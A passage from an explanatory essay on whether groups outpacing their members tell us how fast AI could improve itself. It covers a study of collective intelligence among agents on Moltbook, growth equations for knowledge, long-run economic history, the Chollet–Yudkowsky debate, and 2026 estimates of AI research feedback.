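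Polymath and the balloon search had a shared goal, a common record and a way to check answers. They and the most organised part of Kasparov's online opposition came much closer than Twitter as a whole to meeting the four conditions for counting as one thinker. The internet made it easier to bring the right people together, but someone still had to give them a problem and a way to work on it.

### Two million AI agents

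A network of AI agents might not need so much organisation. Agents don't get tired, and many know more than a typical Twitter user. In early 2026, agents began to post and comment on Moltbook, a social network built for them. According to Fortune (2026), Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, examined whether Moltbook's more than two million agents showed any collective intelligence. The researchers created accounts that looked like ordinary agents and posted problems with known answers. They then waited to see what the other agents would do. The test had three levels, each of which required abilities from the one below:

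| Level | What the researchers posted | Posts | Posts that got a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | At least one correct comment on 4 questions |
| Combining information | School maths problems, with the necessary facts in separate comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Basic interaction | A number from which to continue counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments correct |

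On the hard questions, the agents' discussions reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, scored 7.0 and 15.7 per cent. The gap is almost entirely due to the 98.4 per cent of posts that got no reply. On the 35 questions that got replies, the discussions reached three correct answers, and the two models working alone reached five and seven. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance.

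About three-quarters of the comments on the hard questions were superficial or irrelevant, and only 3.6 per cent contained correct reasoning. Many agents praised the question without trying to answer it. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine AI models to see whether these contained useful hints. Three models did better with the comments, one did the same and five did worse.

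Twelve comments by the agents attempted to solve the school maths problems, and 11 were right, even though a solution required combining facts from several other comments. So the agents had the necessary ability, but they rarely used it because they ignored nine out of ten posts. Even the counting task, which only required reading the last number and writing the next, got no response 70 per cent of the time.

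One weakness of the study is that the researchers didn't post the same problems on a human network. A stranger who posted a difficult chemistry question on Twitter might also get no reply, and people would be right to ignore a request to count. The agents had no particular reason to help either. However, Li and colleagues found the same shallow interaction in ordinary Moltbook posts. Popular posts attracted more replies, but agents rarely replied to one another's replies, and even the most popular discussions averaged only about one and a half replies deep.

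The results show that putting many capable agents on a shared platform doesn't guarantee that they'll cooperate. Agents can cooperate, though, since small teams of AI models combined scattered facts very successfully when researchers told them to pass those facts on.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a true society of agents needs large numbers, autonomy, shared rules and sustained interaction, and that each member must be able to pursue its own objectives even when they conflict with those of the whole. They don't think any existing system of AI agents meets this standard. Twitter's human users seem to meet it easily. Lee and colleagues distinguish a society from a "hive-mind" by whether the members have independent objectives, and by that test Twitter is a society rather than a hive-mind.

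## Whether the comparison shows how fast a system can outpace its parts

MIT's team searched the whole United States for balloons in under nine hours, which one person could not have done in a year. A feat like this does not necessarily show how quickly an artificial mind could surpass its makers, because a group can be fast in three ways, and two of them have little to do with an intelligence explosion.

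### A lead, a saving of time and a growing lead

A group has a lead if, at a given moment, it can do more than one of its members can, as an aircraft manufacturer can. It saves time if it reaches the same result sooner, as the balloon hunters did. Its lead grows if the gap between what the group and its members can do widens from one year to the next.

Suppose a hundred volunteers can map a county in a week, while any one of them would need two years to do it alone. If they still need a week ten years later, their lead over a lone mapper has stayed the same. If they get 10 per cent faster every year, their lead grows steadily. If working faster also leaves them more time to invent better methods, so that the yearly gain rises from 10 per cent to 12 and then 15, each improvement speeds up the next. Only this last, self-reinforcing kind of growth would resemble an intelligence explosion.

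People who study AI often use one term for very different outcomes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to any process in which AI systems help to create better ones, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple or soon stop. Evidence that AI is helping AI researchers therefore doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect.

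### An equation for ideas

Economists have a standard model of how knowledge grows, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In its simplest form,

rate of new knowledge = c × Lᵃ × Aᵇ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge they already have, and c is a constant.

The exponent a determines how much extra researchers help. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce knowledge ten times as fast, because the square root of 100 is 10. A field in which 1,000 people make 20 discoveries a year would make 200 with 100,000 people, but each person would contribute a tenth as much. Output per person could fall because people duplicate one another's work or struggle to keep up with it.

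The exponent b determines whether existing knowledge makes discovery easier or harder. Suppose that knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year at first and the number of researchers never changes:

| b | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 41 | 59 | 83 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 21 | 15 |

If b is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If b is 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the bottom row knowledge would become infinite after 100 years. That can't happen, so the equation would have to stop being accurate before then.

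If a is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would divide every figure in the table by ten. If b were 0.5, the doublings would then take about four, six and eight years, so each would still take longer than the one before. In this model, a group of fixed size can make each doubling faster than the last only if b is above 1.

A growing group can keep up steady progress even if b is below 1, but its progress slows if it stops hiring. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, knowledge eventually grows at a × n/(1 − b). For example, if a and b are both 0.5, a 4 per cent yearly increase in researchers produces a 4 per cent yearly increase in knowledge.

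Modern research seems to depend on this kind of hiring. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry kept doubling density about every two years by adding people. Over four decades, those figures imply a b of about 0.8 if a is 1, or about 0.9 if a is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that b is also below 1 in other industries, including agriculture.

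We can't tell from the chip figures, or from counts of famous discoveries, whether ideas are getting harder to find or large groups of researchers work together badly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) favours the second explanation for science in general, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. He thinks an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do, and wonders why a start-up of ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.

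The two problems might not affect AI systems equally. If ideas are getting harder to find, they will be harder for machines to find too. But if people waste effort because they can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, AI systems that can copy one another's skills might waste less. They could also waste effort in new ways, since identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two million years of growth

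The longest record of a human group outpacing its members is the history of the world economy. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits estimates of world output over two million years with three eras, each of which grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In the rounded figures that Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has given for each era, output doubled this often:

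| Era | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | About 900 years |
| Industry | About 15 years |

Hanson (1998) suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might enter a still faster era within about fifty years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. But three eras provide only two transitions, and a pattern in two transitions may not repeat.

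Others describe the same history as a continuous acceleration. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy finds that, on average, the larger the world economy has become, the faster it has doubled. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, far faster than in the Middle Ages. However, in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had modelled this history said the data were so bad that mathematics may offer little more insight than informal debate. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, so researchers must reconstruct it from scattered evidence.

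World output is also a poor measure of intelligence. If a village of 100 people grows into two villages of 100 that live the same way, output doubles, but neither village can do anything new. For most of history, extra output went largely into feeding more people.

Those extra people may still explain the acceleration. Better farming supports more people, who have more ideas, some of which improve farming further. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth equation's two exponents add together, and growth accelerates whenever a + b is above 1. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.8, growth would slow down in a population of fixed size but speed up in one that grew in proportion to its knowledge. This is close to Henrich's account of a collective brain, in which a larger population has more chances to improve on what it copies.

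The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population growth falls at high levels of development, and that a population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility. It does not settle whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent period without acceleration.

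Much of humanity's acceleration may therefore have come from adding people rather than improving them. This pattern could apply quite well to AI, because it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a new researcher but only minutes to start another copy of an AI model, if there are chips to run it on.

### A whole that improved while its parts stayed the same

Human brains grew a great deal over the two million years of Hanson's hunting era but have changed little since people began to farm. So only the last ten thousand years or so show a group improving while its members' brains stayed nearly fixed. Even then, the members changed in other ways, since each generation could learn better methods than the last.

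The farming and industrial eras therefore show that a group can become vastly more capable without better brains. It can add members, divide up their work, teach them more and keep better records. But this evidence covers only human members, so we can't infer from it how fast a group would improve if it could also redesign its members' brains.

Redesigning the members might not increase the group's lead over them. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a team of AI models that learned from its own work ended with a smaller lead over its members than it had started with, because the members improved too. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without the gap between the whole and its parts growing, if both improved together. To detect it, we would have to compare the AI at the end with the AI at the beginning, or with humans.

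### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, used the history of civilisation to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quotes much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet's argument is roughly:

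1. Most of our problem-solving ability is in our civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and not in our individual brains.
2. Civilisation already uses its tools to make better tools, so it has been improving itself for a long time.
3. Its progress has nevertheless been roughly linear, because improvement in one part meets bottlenecks in others.
4. AI systems will become further parts of this process.

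Conclusion: AI will not cause an intelligence explosion.

The first premise is plausible. Chollet mentions children who grow up without human company and never acquire language, and says that no individual will create a superhuman AI alone. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly finds no good example of one clever person making a cleverer one. He thinks the explosion in technology has come from billions of people using tools for thinking.

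The third premise is much weaker. Chollet's evidence is that physics made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than it did in 1920. Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world output refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello likes the idea of civilisation as an extension of the brain but makes the same objection.

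Both sides can find support in the chip industry, because whether its progress looks linear depends on what we count. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so we can't tell whether relativity counts for more than everything since. Even exponential growth would not be enough for an explosion, because an economy that always takes 15 years to double grows at a constant percentage rate.

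Even if scientific progress has been linear, Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow. The number of scientists rose enormously over the twentieth century, so if progress only kept its pace, it needed more and more research effort to do so. AI systems that can do research would supply some of that effort. Chollet, however, says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while their computers stay the same. He guesses that research would go about 50 times as fast. That figure may be wrong, but it would be strange if research went no faster at all.

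This thought experiment, however, is about saving time. In a field that moved 50 times as fast, each new idea could still be harder to find than the last, and the easy ideas would run out 50 times sooner.

Yudkowsky's most concrete counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go in 2017. People had built up their knowledge of the game over thousands of years, with a literature of famous games and generations of teachers. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days. So a single system doesn't always need a civilisation's accumulated knowledge to surpass it.

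But Go was unusually easy to learn in this way. The program could play a game in moments at almost no cost, and the rules determined who won. A new drug has to go through trials in patients, and a new way to train AI may take weeks to test on an expensive computer. The example shows that a system can surpass accumulated human knowledge when it can generate its own experience cheaply, but it doesn't show how much of science allows this.

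Chollet's fourth premise has held up well so far. AI companies still need researchers, chip factories, power stations and investors, and their models contribute to this larger effort. Progress could still accelerate rapidly, though, because speeding up one part of a system can make the whole much faster if that part was the bottleneck.

### Redesigning the parts

Yudkowsky expects an AI to improve much faster than we have, based on the same history. All of humanity's gains from farming, science and computers came even though people could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better algorithms for thinking. An AI could make all of these improvements to itself.

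He explains the possible outcomes by comparing AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. He uses the reactor as a simple example of feedback, not as evidence. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that uranium releases late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons in both cases, but the generations are much shorter when the reaction doesn't depend on the late neutrons.

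An intelligence explosion likewise depends on the strength of the feedback and the length of each round. In human societies, a round can take decades, because an idea has to reach students, laboratories and factories before it leads to the next. An AI that improved its own software might complete a round in weeks, but if it needed better chips first, it would have to wait for someone to build a factory.

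Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 and self-improvement soon stops. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the rounds are short.

His argument establishes that an AI would have a feedback loop that human civilisation lacks, but not that the loop would be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues make this precise by adding a second term to the growth equation. Better algorithms make an AI more capable, and a more capable AI discovers better algorithms. Progress then accelerates by itself if

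b + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in its cause. Suppose b is 0.5. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes the AI 1 per cent more capable, and this speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If discovery speeds up by 0.7 per cent instead, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

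Some tasks offer poor returns on extra ability. Suppose an AI gets a benefit equal to the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, and then reinvests that benefit. After 1,000 units of work, the benefit is 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the benefit only to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives a similar example in which the speed of self-improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line.

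The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance. A linear gain on a test may still matter more than it appears to. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in a chess program's rating, yet a player with a given rating lead wins the same share of games however strong both players are.

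He also points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. We might expect it to have taken that long if each improvement in brains were far harder than the last. He rightly calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. Natural selection was not directed at designing brains, and we can't easily say how large either step was.

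### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Researchers can now try to measure the feedback instead of inferring it from history, and Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt in September 2026. They ask whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter sense than the one used here.

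They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many tests. Their calculation follows one point of improvement around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes researchers more productive, so research effort rises by some percentage.
2. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability, eventually rises by about the same percentage. They infer this because both quantities have been roughly tripling each year.
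3. A gain of about 15 per cent in efficiency raises the index by another point.

The loop sustains itself if one point leads to at least one more, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of this period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

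At 9 per cent, each point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.36 of a point, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points including the first. In this model, AI would multiply the effect of people's work on AI, but the gains would shrink towards zero if outside inputs stopped growing.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues admit. It also describes how much faster people work, but research requires more than labour. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These gains would amount to only 2 to 4 per cent per point if they applied to the same 16 points.

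The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold growth for large models to tenfold growth. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates change the result considerably:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point | Further points from one point, at 9 per cent |
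|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, the loop already sustains itself, but that row is probably too optimistic because it combines high estimates of both algorithmic progress and how much AI helps researchers. It covers the whole training process, whereas the other two rows cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. Still, the conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends heavily on a number that experts estimate at anywhere from 2.5 to 10.

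The 9 per cent is also an average, so the recent figure may be higher. Suppose Anthropic's staff became a third more productive over the first eight points, then tripled their productivity over the last eight. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15 per cent per point, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

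Another method in the paper suggests that the feedback is weaker. Earlier research implies that one more ECI point helps an AI company about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of its model. How much the extra copies help depends on their importance to the company's research, which its spending should roughly reflect. If a fifth of the research budget goes on running AI researchers, one point adds about 3 to 6 per cent to research effort. To reach 15 per cent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on them. No company publishes this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. The estimate of a point's value is old and combines two separate studies, so this method is no more reliable than the first.

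Together, these figures make it more likely than not that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining when researchers collected them, but they are too rough to show how close it was.

### Why an acceleration might stop

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. As in Amdahl's law, the part of the work that AI can't speed up would limit the overall speedup. If AI eliminated the cost of half the computing needed to train a model, the company would still have to pay for the other half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at, and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere.

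Other possible bottlenecks include data, human judgement and computers for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software could sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware. If so, an AI wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. But some evidence suggests that recent algorithms work best on very large computers, so better algorithms might bring only limited gains until companies build more hardware.

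AI may also improve first at tasks whose results are easy to check. A program can quickly measure whether a change made code run faster, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was good. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the lowest branches. If the robots can't climb, they will fill many baskets in the first hour and very few after that.

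AI could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising algorithms while improving much less at medicine, law or running a household. This might still transform the economy, but it would not be an explosion in general intelligence.

### Which group an AI has to beat

A reader of Yudkowsky's paper asked in 2013 whether an AI would have to surpass the most intelligent group of humans before it took off. People often imagine that it will take off once it matches one human researcher at AI research. The reader suggested that until the AI surpassed the group, the group would have more influence than the AI on how fast AI improved.

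This corrects a mistake. A single AI as good as one researcher would add one researcher's work to a company that already employs thousands. If a is 0.5 and the company has 5,000 researchers, one more would speed up progress by about 0.01 per cent.

But an AI company would run many copies. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands. If a workforce grew a hundredfold and a were still 0.5, progress would be ten times as fast, even if no copy was better than the people it joined. The group of copies could therefore surpass the human group long before any one copy did. The number of useful copies a company could run would depend on its chips, and a tenfold speedup would depend on how well the copies divided their work.

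Progress could become self-sustaining while people still did most of the research. Suppose a company's staff contribute 100 units of research effort and its AI contributes 50. A new model scores one ECI point higher and contributes 75. Total effort rises by about 17 per cent, from 150 to 175, which exceeds Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold, although people still do more than half the work. A 50 per cent jump from one point is a generous assumption. But acceleration depends on how quickly the AI's contribution rises relative to the total, and it can rise quickly before it becomes the larger share. The reader was right about when AI would dominate its own improvement, but wrong if they meant that nothing dramatic could happen earlier.

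Yudkowsky thinks the human group is less formidable than its size suggests. An AI has to outdo only the people who improve AI. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. Those who do must sleep, spend years in education and explain themselves in words. He also cites Kasparov's win over the online voters, but he accepts that they played far better together than the best of them could have alone.

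That group is becoming more capable because it uses AI. If a new model helps every researcher work twice as fast, a future AI that works without people will have to outdo researchers who have that help. For a time, people working with AI may stay ahead of both people alone and AI alone.

According to figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than individual researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step well is important, but the comparison doesn't test whether the model could replace a whole research group.

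The NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, comes closer to such a test. Each contestant builds on the previous record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4 per cent each. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500, and that most of this time went on ideas that failed.

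METR then let six AI models work separately on a version that the contestants had already highly optimised, with only small contributions from AI agents. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000. METR's uncertain estimate is that people would have needed about $10,000 to improve that version by 4 per cent. A whole community had already found the easiest gains over many attempts, so the models had to find harder ones.

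Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models behind the 9 per cent estimate. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000 per researcher, which suggests that researchers find the tools very useful. To tell whether the feedback has become self-sustaining, we would also need to know how much faster they are making discoveries.
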